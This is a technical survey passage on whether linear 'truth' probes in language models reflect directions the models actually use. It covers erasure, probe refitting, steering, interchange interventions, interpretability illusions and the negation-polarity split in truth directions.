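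Erasing a property at one layer doesn't keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed word classes from one of BERT's first seven layers, again with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. After removal from a layer in the second half, they lost 17 to 46. Later layers may rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from other information about the words. With a truth probe, if the researcher edits only the closing full stop, later attention heads can also bring the relevant information back from earlier positions, which still hold the whole statement.

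Belrose and colleagues tried to block such recovery with a procedure called concept scrubbing. It erases the property at the first layer, runs the edited activations through the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and repeats this through the last layer. Each eraser must be fitted on the edited activations because earlier edits change what later layers produce. They used the procedure to erase information about parts of speech and measured how much worse the model predicted text, in bits per byte.

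| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | LEACE | Older method (SAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |

Both erasers remove the linear information about word classes, but SAL does much more damage because it ignores correlations between features. The loss after an erasure therefore depends on the method as well as on how much the model relied on the property. Even the less damaging method may do more than remove word classes. A predictor based only on token frequencies would score 2.66 on the Pythia data, and the scrubbed Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B score worse than that.

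### Refitting the probe

Jiang combined refitting, INLP and random controls in a single study, but none of its tasks concerns truth. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are currently open, up to ten. In a third task, it must track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements.

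The main experiments used five kinds of small network, each with four layers and vectors of 128 entries: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which keeps a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks. Training each kind four times on each of three tasks gave 60 runs. In each run, Jiang fitted a logistic probe for the correct answer at the first layer where the answer was readable, projected out one direction, and fitted the probe again. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 runs. Both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on parity, and accuracy changed substantially in only one of them.

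This is mathematically expected for two of the tasks. The mean activations for the bracket task's eleven possible answers can differ along up to ten directions, and those for the rearrangement task's six answers can differ along up to five, so removing a single direction was unlikely to erase the answer in either task. Jiang also removed all of a probe's directions together, and the refitted probe still recovered.

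A parity probe is a better model of a truth probe because parity has only two values. Removing the difference between the class means would have linearly erased parity on the fitting data, but Jiang removed only directions given by the probe weights. The probes were fitted to rescaled activations, which can make the weights favour coordinates with little variance, as in the $(2y, y)$ example. Jiang recognised this problem in a larger Mamba model, where the parity direction carried no more variance than a random one and removing it had almost no effect.

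Jiang then ran INLP and removed the resulting directions while the model was running. On parity and the rearrangement task, the model lost 78% to 98% of its above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 4% for random subspaces of the same size. The main text reports that removing one direction had caused losses of 0 to 4.9% on these tasks, but an appendix gives drops of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity. The contrast between the two methods may therefore be smaller than the main text suggests.

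Jiang ran the same test on two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. The test allowed up to 256 directions, a third of each model's 768 dimensions. All figures are averages over four runs.

| Model and task | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
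| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 256 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance (0.5 for parity and about 0.09 for brackets) before the limit, so Jiang reads the losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. That holds only if INLP removed nothing else the model needed. The random subspaces can't show this, because they control for the number of dimensions removed, but a random direction is unlikely to remove the correlated features that a probe picks up. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia-160M on parity.

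The layer at which the direction is erased also matters. On parity, Jiang erased the target in one of the last three of Pythia's 12 layers and in one of the last two of Mamba's 24. Because the target was the answer, a large loss this close to the output mainly confirms that the output stage reads the answer from the residual stream. Erasing a truth probe's direction in the middle of a network tests something less obvious, because the model may still have several ways to reach its answer.

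One of the small Mamba runs lost no accuracy after INLP, but the erasure missed some of the parity information, so the run is no evidence that the model could do without parity. INLP removed 23 directions, after which a new linear probe for parity scored 0.514. Jiang describes this as the only case in the main experiments where a completed erasure caused no loss. But the erasure was at the last of four layers, after which only the final normalisation and the output head should remain, and these process each position separately. The edited vector must therefore still have contained the parity in a form that the linear probe missed. The normalisation could have helped to recover it, since it divides by the vector's size, which a linear probe can't compute.

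The layer where a probe is most accurate can also differ from the layer where removing its direction does the most harm. In Mamba-130M, the bracket probe was most accurate at the last layer, at 99%, but removing its direction there lowered performance by only 0.7%. The same edit four layers earlier lowered it by 46%. In Pythia-160M, the edit also did the most harm four layers before the layer where the probe was most accurate.

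In the first layer of Jiang's small transformer, all four heads spread their attention in nearly the same way on the bracket task. Jiang infers from this that no single head is necessary, but didn't test it by removing the heads one by one. Removing 32 probe directions from that layer's output eliminated 83% of the model's above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for random directions. It is therefore plausible that the model can do without any one head but needs the directions they all write to.

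### Twenty truth probes and a dispute over redundancy

A 2023 experiment found a similar pattern with truth itself, using contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe without truth labels. The method takes two versions of a question, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and trains the probe to give them probabilities that add up to one and are not both close to one half. The experiment tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions.

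The experimenter fitted 20 such probes, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy decreased only slightly over the series. For UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% with the first probe to 91% with the second. When the experimenter instead projected out the mean difference, the accuracy of both this method and ordinary supervised probes dropped to about 50%.

Untrained probes with random weights were also fairly accurate when the experimenter could choose which end counted as "true", though the trained probes did better. A random direction in a high-dimensional space has only a small component along the difference between the class means. If that component is often enough to separate the classes, the difference must be large compared with the noise in most directions, so finding 20 good perpendicular probes is less remarkable.

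The experimenter concluded that the many probes did not come from intrinsic redundancy in the data, since one direction contained all the linearly available information. A reader offered a counterexample. Suppose a vector has $n$ coordinates, each equal to the same quantity $X$ plus a tiny independent error. Removing the average of the coordinates removes almost all information about $X$, but the reader considered such data plainly redundant because each coordinate alone was a nearly perfect copy of $X$.

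The experimenter replied that "redundant" can mean two things. It can mean that many perpendicular directions each predict the label, which both sides accepted for these activations. It can also mean that no single projection removes the label, and the experimenter wanted to rule out only this. The reader answered that the second property measures how nonlinear the label is and shouldn't be called redundancy.

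The reader's argument about what the mean-difference result shows is stronger. When two classes have equal means, no linear probe can beat a constant prediction under a convex loss. Apart from sampling error and outliers, the fall to 50% was therefore guaranteed, whether the activations had held 20 copies of the signal or one. Another commenter similarly suggested that the result may be more a fact about linear algebra than about language models. But the 20 probes don't show that the model stores 20 separate copies either, since a signal written once can also support several perpendicular probes.

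The activations alone can't show whether the model has a spare copy of $y$, because the vector $(y, y)$ can be described either as two copies of $y$ on separate coordinates or as a single, stronger copy along $(1, 1)$. The descriptions differ only in how the model produces and uses the vector. The model has a spare copy if one head writes the first coordinate, another head writes the second, and later layers can read either. It has none if one head writes along $(1, 1)$ and later layers read the sum. Refitting a probe gives the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires intervening on the heads that write the signal or the layers that read it.

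## Whether the model's answers depend on the probe direction

To test whether a model's answers depend on the probe's direction, a researcher has to change the activations along that direction while the model runs and record its answers. Refitting a probe after an ablation can show that truth is still readable from the activations, but it doesn't test this dependence.

### Deleting, adding and exchanging a coordinate

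Let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $c = w \cdot h$ be the coordinate of an activation $h$ along it. Researchers edit this coordinate in three main ways:

| Edit | New activation | New coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $h - c\,w$ | $0$ |
| Steering | $h + \alpha w$ | $c + \alpha$ |
| Interchange | $h + (c_{\text{source}} - c)\,w$ | $c_{\text{source}}$ |

Ablation tests whether the value is necessary for the model to answer correctly. Steering and interchange test whether changing the value alone is sufficient to change the answer as the new value predicts. An interchange takes the new value from a second input, the source, and leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ unchanged.

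Zero can lie below the usual values for both true and false statements, as with the core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied, so ablation may push every verdict towards "false". An interchange that takes its value from a false statement instead gives a true statement a value that is common among false ones.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, call a direction intervention-faithful if the output after such an edit matches what the new value implies. This is a stricter test than whether the output changes at all.

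Steering is the weakest evidence about whether a model ordinarily uses the probe direction, because the researcher can choose any $\alpha$. For example, just before the output, some vector raises the score of the word "true" and lowers that of "false". Adding enough of this vector will make the model call every statement true, even if the model never computed whether any of them was true.

### Steering towards true answers

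Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2 models along probe directions while the models labelled statements as true or false. Adding the direction to the activations of false statements shifted the models towards answering "true", and subtracting it from the activations of true statements shifted them towards answering "false". Difference-of-means directions had a larger effect than logistic regression directions, although the two kinds of probe were similarly accurate, so a probe's accuracy did not determine how strongly its direction influenced the answers.

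Li and colleagues steered individual heads. They took the heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output of each one at every token the model generated:

$$a = W_O\,(r + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the intervention raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%.

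Multiplying out the bracket gives $W_O r + \alpha\sigma W_O\theta$. The second term is the same for every question, so it contains no information about which answer is true. That information must already be in the other activations, and adding the vector changes how later layers use it. The addition could also raise the share of truthful answers by making the model more cautious, since "I have no comment" counts as truthful on this benchmark. The main score multiplies that share by the share of informative answers to penalize such caution, but Li and colleagues still found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

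In the unsteered LLaMA-7B, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. This gap suggests that the model's ordinary answers didn't closely follow the information the probes detected, though it isn't an exact measure of unused knowledge, because classifying a given answer and generating one are different tasks. Steering may have helped because the model made little use of these directions on its own. Li and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism.

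### Cones of directions that flip answers

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for directions that control a model's verdicts instead of fitting a probe. They asked five models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Using gradient descent, they looked for a direction that met three conditions:

1. Adding it to the activations of a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
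2. Ablating it from those of a true statement makes the model answer "No".
3. Neither edit changes the replies to unrelated instructions much.

Yu and colleagues extended the search to sets of perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$. The truth cone consists of all combinations $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$ whose weights $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative and not all zero, and each combination is meant to have the same effects. To test a cone, they drew 64 random combinations from it and intervened at every layer. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong, by the number of dimensions in the cone.

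| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

One direction was enough to flip nearly every answer in all five models. Cones of up to five dimensions also worked almost perfectly in the larger models, but much less well in the two smaller models. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions begin to capture unrelated features. The irregular results for Qwen2.5-3B could also mean that the search sometimes failed to find a good cone.

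Ablating any one of several perpendicular directions can flip an answer even though the others remain. Suppose true statements have the coordinates $(1, 1)$, false ones have $(0, 0)$, and the model answers "Yes" if the sum exceeds 1.5. Ablating either coordinate reduces a true statement's sum to 1, so the answer becomes "No". A refitted probe could still tell the statements apart perfectly from the remaining coordinate.

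These directions may control the word "Yes" rather than a judgement about truth. The search rewards "Yes" for false statements and "No" for true ones, so a direction that favours one word over the other would satisfy both conditions. The third condition does little to exclude this, because most of the unrelated instructions don't call for a yes-or-no answer. Asking "Is this statement false?" would help distinguish the two, since a direction that represents truth should then have the opposite effect on whether the model says "Yes". The single directions worked best at 60% to 75% of the model's depth and at the last token, where the model may already be preparing its answer.

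### What a probe and an answer share

In Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues removed the features relevant to both a truthfulness probe and the model's next word. The probe's average score fell by 93%, and the next word often changed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same kind of ablation changed the next word in only 17% of prompts.

This shows that the probe and the output have common causes, but not that one affects the other. The features could influence the next word through the probe's direction, or they could influence the direction and the next word separately. Palit and colleagues selected these features because they mattered for both, so it isn't surprising that removing them changed both. An interchange along the probe's direction alone would be more informative. Palit and colleagues also counted any change in the most likely next word, which need not be a change in the model's verdict on a statement.

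The features raise doubts about whether the probe detects truth. One of the most informative features, in layer 9, activates strongly on the names of cities and countries. Palit and colleagues call it a falsehood detector because many false statements in their data contain geographical mismatches, such as the wrong capital for a country. But true statements about capitals also contain such names, so a feature that responded only to the names couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

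### Probe directions that leave the answers unchanged

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) directly tested how an ablation affects a model's answers. They gave Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, prompts containing falsehoods about 25 facts. The model usually answered correctly when they stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth. But it often accepted a falsehood that a question only presupposed, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", and it failed on 18 of the 25 facts with this wording.

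Across five wordings of each falsehood, the model made 29 errors. Davide and Collovà converted activations from the later layers into word scores and still found the correct name among the ten highest-scoring words in 25 of these errors. They then ablated several directions in layers 19 to 29 to see whether the correct answer would return.

| Direction ablated | Answers corrected (of 25) | Answers changed (of 25) |
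|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| Correct name | 0 | 12 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| Truth probe | 0 | 3 |

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts about other facts to tell true premises from false ones. Davide and Collovà conclude that a direction can be decodable without controlling what the model generates. Their result is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's direction, because the probe was only about 61% accurate in the layers where they ablated that direction, compared with 77% at layer 10.

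A more basic problem is that deleting the direction shouldn't have restored the correct answers even if the model used it. If the direction helps the model notice false premises, deleting it should make the model miss more of them. The 96 prompts where the model resisted the falsehood would be a better place to look for that harm. On the 25 failures, strengthening the signal for a false premise would be a better test than deleting the direction.

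Deleting the direction for the false name makes the model less likely to produce that particular name, because Davide and Collovà derived the direction from the matrices that turn activations into word scores. When they ablated the direction for the correct name on prompts that the model had answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 of 116 answers, though the model still wrote suitable sentences. The contrast between 11 corrections and none therefore mainly reflects the difference between a direction tied to a word and a general signal about the premise.

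*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares two probes of Qwen3-1.7B. Both read the last token of a question before the model starts to answer. One predicts whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer, and the other predicts whether its answer will be correct.

Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed their activations along the refusal direction. A push of 0.9 times the activation's average length made 97% of the answers open with a refusal phrase, typically beginning with "As". Only 30% became actual refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway. Simply forcing the model to start with such a phrase had about the same effect. The direction therefore seems to control how the answer opens, and the rest follows from that opening. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers.

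Pushing along the correctness direction had no comparable effect. The few answers that changed were mostly the same borderline cases, and the effect was similar whichever way Kazei pushed. This suggests that pushing disturbed the model generally rather than changing the represented value.

This null result is weak evidence about probes that judge finished statements. A model can always produce the words "true" and "false", but to answer a question correctly it needs a specific fact, and Kazei notes that a single direction can't supply one. The correctness probe was also weak in this model. Its accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points above that of the best classifier using only information about the question, which is within the variation between test splits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions, so a null result there would be more informative.

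Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also appear to disagree within one model. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B yes-or-no questions in pairs that swapped the cause and the effect. They found the direction along which the activations in each pair differed most and projected it out at layer 27. This reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the paired questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Yet changing the coordinate along that direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, whereas replacing the entire activation with one from a matched question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers.

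The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Ding and Zhang chose the direction because it contained the largest difference within the pairs, and layer 27 is close to the output, so removing that difference there should make the predictions more alike, whatever the direction represents. Similarly, replacing a whole activation so late may mainly copy the other question's answer. The ablation also used questions that agree with common sense, while the replacement used questions whose premises contradict it. The two results therefore don't show that the same behaviour depends on the direction but can't be changed through it.

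### How fitting can select an unused direction

Part of the disagreement between these studies may come from how researchers fit their probes. Emneby and colleagues studied probes that predict a number, where the effect is easy to calculate. They described the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated. The probe's weight on each component can then be found separately by minimising

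$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the activation's coordinate along the component for example $j$, $f_j$ is the target, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Both $z$ and $f$ have a mean of zero. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z, f)}{\operatorname{var}(z) + \lambda/n}.$$

This is ordinary least squares when $\lambda = 0$ and ridge regression when $\lambda > 0$. In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$. Least squares divides this covariance by the component's variance, $\sigma_z^2$, so the weight is about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt{n})$ and grows as the variance shrinks.

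For instance, with 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, an unrelated component gets a least-squares weight of about 0.001 if its standard deviation is 10, and about 0.11 if its standard deviation is 0.1. A penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$ adds 1.25 to both denominators, which barely changes the first weight but reduces the second to about 0.001.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. The prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", and the model had to supply the next digit, for the decade. They replaced the coordinate along the probe's direction in one person's activation, at the last token of the name in layer 8, with another person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its prediction should move to the other person's decade.

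They compared both kinds of probe with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose interchange best produces the other person's decade. The probe error is the mean squared error in predicting the birth year, with years scaled to a variance of 1. The interchange error is in squared decades.

| Direction | Probe error | Interchange error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
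|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted birth year most accurately, but interchange interventions along its direction had the same error as no intervention. The ridge probe predicted less accurately but influenced the output nearly as much as the DAS direction. Its effect was still only partial, with the typical error falling from about 3.7 decades to 2.7, compared with 2.5 for DAS. Some of the remaining error may come from the model's own mistakes about birth dates, because the target was the person's true decade of birth, not the decade the model would have given.

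These probe errors were measured on the same people used to fit the probes. On held-out people, the error was 0.38 for the least-squares probe and 0.28 for the ridge probe, so an ordinary held-out test would have favoured the ridge probe, which has the better direction. But held-out tests don't always help. In a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's held-out error, yet moving along its direction had almost no effect on the output.

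For a label with two values, the covariance between the activations and the label is proportional to the difference of the class means, $\delta$. Without a penalty, least squares therefore gives the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is also the logistic-regression direction under the idealised conditions described earlier. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches $\delta$. This could explain why Marks and Tegmark found larger effects with the difference of means than with logistic regression. But the difference of means may not always be best, since the interchange error for birth years rose again when the penalty became too strong.

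The theory covers probes for numerical targets, not logistic probes, and Emneby and colleagues tested only one language model. They also chose the penalty that gave the lowest interchange error, so the close match with DAS doesn't come from decoding alone. For truth probes, the results imply that finding no effect along one fitted direction doesn't rule out an effect along another. A researcher could fit probes with several penalties, choose one by its effect on the model's answers to some statements, and test it on others.

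### Interventions through a dormant pathway

A successful intervention can mislead too. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an interpretability illusion in 2023, in which an edit changes the output through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Three coordinates are enough to construct an example. Let

$$h = (y,\ 0,\ y), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

where $y$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The model computes its answer from the third coordinate. It ignores the first, and the second is always zero, although the output would respond if it weren't.

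Now take a probe along $w = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which separates true from false statements perfectly. For a false statement with a true source, the interchange adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the activation:

$$(-1, 0, -1) \rightarrow (0, 1, -1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 - 1 = 1.$$

This equals the output for a true statement. Ablating $w$ gives $(y/2, -y/2, y)$ and an output of 0, so the direction also passes a test of necessity. But the model never uses this direction on ordinary inputs. The probe reads the first coordinate, and the edit changes the output by moving the second away from zero.

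Interchanging only the first coordinate, or only the second, would have no effect, which would reveal the problem. Emneby and colleagues try to limit the risk by using only coordinates that real inputs produce. In this example, the new coordinate along $w$ comes from a real statement, but the full activation, $(0, 1, -1)$, never occurs naturally.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the test would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. A feature spread over many coordinates will often have some part that later layers ignore, and this alone doesn't make an edit misleading. The reply concerns how to recognise illusions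 and how common they are, so a successful interchange still doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses the direction.

The risk depends on how the researcher finds the direction. In the example, the difference of means is $(2, 0, 2)$, which gives the dormant coordinate no weight because it never varies. A search that optimises the model's answers, like the one for truth cones, can select any direction that produces the desired word, including a dormant one. Truth cones are thus stronger evidence that a researcher can control the model's answers than that the model normally uses these directions to produce them.

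### Moving an activation into another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether an attention head's output can carry a computation from one prompt to another. The experiments covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tasks such as arithmetic and calculating dates or times, but not truth. Quirke distinguished four properties of a head:

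1. It is necessary if zeroing it damages one task more than the others.
2. It is decodable if a simple classifier can identify the task or operation from its output.
3. Its ablation is reversible if restoring its original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Its computation is transferable if moving its output into a different prompt makes the model perform the operation requested in the original one.

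In Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke found five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on calculations with clock times, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. After Quirke zeroed the leading head, restoring its original output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage. Classifiers could also identify tasks from the heads with reasonable accuracy. By these measures, the leading head looked like a good candidate for selecting the operation.

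Quirke then moved that head's output from prompts that asked for addition to matching prompts that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head therefore seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. This is less surprising given that the head is in the first layer, where heads can only combine information about individual tokens.

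None of the heads Quirke tested showed clean transfer, though the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method did detect task vectors already known to be reusable, but only in prompts that left the task open. When Quirke trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction three times, one run had a compact signal that could override the requested operation, and the method found it. The negative results therefore don't prove that the larger models lack a transferable signal for choosing an operation.

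A comparable test for truth would replace the coordinate of a false statement about an animal, measured along the probe's direction, with that of a true statement about a city. If the direction represents truth across topics, the model's verdict should move towards "true". The control would use the coordinate of a false statement about a city. If the verdict moved just as much, the edit would be transferring something about cities instead of truth. If the test succeeded when both statements were about cities but failed when the topics differed, the model might still use the direction to judge statements about cities.

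## When a direction would count as the model's own concept of truth

A direction that passes the cross-topic test is decodable and used by the model, but it could still track plausibility instead of truth if the true statements on both topics are also the plausible ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a model represents truth internally if it has some way of tagging a sentence as true or false and uses that tag, together with other information, to determine its output. A plausibility tag could affect the output in much the same way, so a researcher has to rule out such alternatives.

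### Rivals that coincide with truth

To fit and test a truth probe, researchers need statements whose truth value is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties coincide with truth on such statements, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. Only statements on which truth and the rival disagree can separate the two:

| Rival | Statements that separate it from truth | True examples | False examples |
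|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Negated statements whose false versions are the more likely text | Beijing is not in Peru. | Beijing is not in China. |
| Common belief | Surprising facts and misconceptions | Bananas are berries. | Bats are blind. |
| Agreement with the prompt | True and false statements after an instruction to be dishonest | Water contains hydrogen. | Water contains no hydrogen. |
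| Sentence polarity | Affirmative and negated statements, half of each kind true | Penguins cannot fly. | Penguins can fly. |
| Topic cues | Statements in which each name is equally common in true and false ones | Lima is in Peru. Oslo is in Norway. | Lima is in Norway. Oslo is in Peru. |

Marks and Tegmark's negated datasets are a good test of whether a probe tracks truth or plausibility. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish–English translations. Probes trained on other datasets still often separated true statements from false ones, so in that model they weren't just tracking likelihood. But a direction for implausibility would also separate these statements, so the same probe has to work on affirmative statements too, without a change of sign.

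Common belief is harder to exclude because models learn from human text and may share human misconceptions. If a model treats "bats are blind" as fact, a direction for its own concept of truth should mark that statement as true. The test should therefore use only misconceptions that the model rejects when asked directly. TruthfulQA is the usual source, but the answers to some of its questions, such as which countries have longer working hours than Mexico, can change.

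Topic cues can remain even in closely matched pairs. Vicidomini's paired sentences share a subject and end in a full stop, but some completions may still be more common in the false sentences. Swapping the same names between statements, as in the last row of the table, prevents this. In practice, no dataset can separate truth from acceptance by scientists, because researchers would need statements they know to be true but scientists reject.

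### Negation and a second truth direction

Negation has produced the clearest results of these tests. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested classifiers like those Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to recognise true statements from a model's activations. Adding negated sentences to a set of common facts lowered the classifiers' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They took six sets of affirmative statements, on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and made a negated version of each by inserting "not". They recorded the residual stream of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the last token in layer 12 and fitted this formula by least squares:

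$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset. The truth value $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and the polarity $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and with negated ones it runs the opposite way. On topics not used to fit the directions, the AUC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while the AUC along $t_P$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

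A probe fitted only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart, because $p$ is always 1. The difference of means then points along $t_G + t_P$. For negated statements, true and false activations differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$, so the gap between their average scores on this probe is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

The probe therefore works on negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, falls to chance if both have the same length, and ranks false negated statements above true ones if $t_P$ is longer. The last case occurs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where an axis that Vicidomini fitted on affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, $t_P$ is about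 1.6 times as long as $t_G$.

Vicidomini also fitted his truth axis on a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. The resulting axis had an absolute cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and 0.157 with the general one. The formula predicts this, since the differences are $2(t_G + t_P)$ and $2(t_G - t_P)$, and a balanced mixture of them varies most along the longer of $t_G$ and $t_P$. The method would give a "truth axis" that reverses true and false for negated statements.

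The polarity-sensitive direction can naturally be interpreted as representing $\tau p$, the truth value of the sentence without "not". For "Beijing is not in China", $\tau$ and $p$ are both −1, so $\tau p$ is 1. The model could compute this value just by detecting that Beijing and China go together. On this interpretation, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes an association between words with the truth value of the whole sentence.

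Bürger and colleagues report that the subspace stays two-dimensional when they add German translations and statements containing "and" or "or", and that $t_G$ also works on these. They found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models. The failure on negated statements therefore doesn't show that these models lack a general truth direction, although the evidence for one comes from datasets of simple facts.

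### Criteria for a representation of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, all of which a direction can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three for linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is singular. Applied to truth, they come to this:

| Criterion | Proposed by | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
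| Accuracy | Herrmann and Levinstein | The probe is mostly right about facts that the model should know. |
| Coherence | Herrmann and Levinstein | Its scores agree across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements. |
| Uniformity | Herrmann and Levinstein | The same way of reading truth works across subjects. |
| Information | Harding | A probe can predict truth on held-out statements. |
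| Use | Both | The model relies on the information in a way that suits the property. |
| Misrepresentation | Harding | The activation can be wrong about a statement, and correcting it improves the output. |

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a direction is the model's own concept of truth, because the rival explanations above could also account for it. A researcher can also test whether the direction is coherent, even without knowing any truth values. For example, a coherent probe should label exactly one of "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" as true. But coherence isn't enough either, because other properties are also coherent, including truth in the world of a particular novel.

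The use criterion is difficult to test because a model's output depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they would output different things. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example in which a model is told that it is raining and asked to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, rather than to judge whether a statement is true. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the newspaper, the represented truth value has influenced a practical choice. The interventions on LLaMA-2 described earlier changed only whether the model output the label "true" or "false".

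Harding turns use into a test with three conditions:

1. The ablation makes every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers less certain about the property.
2. It leaves the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged.
3. The output gets worse in a way that fits the loss of that property.

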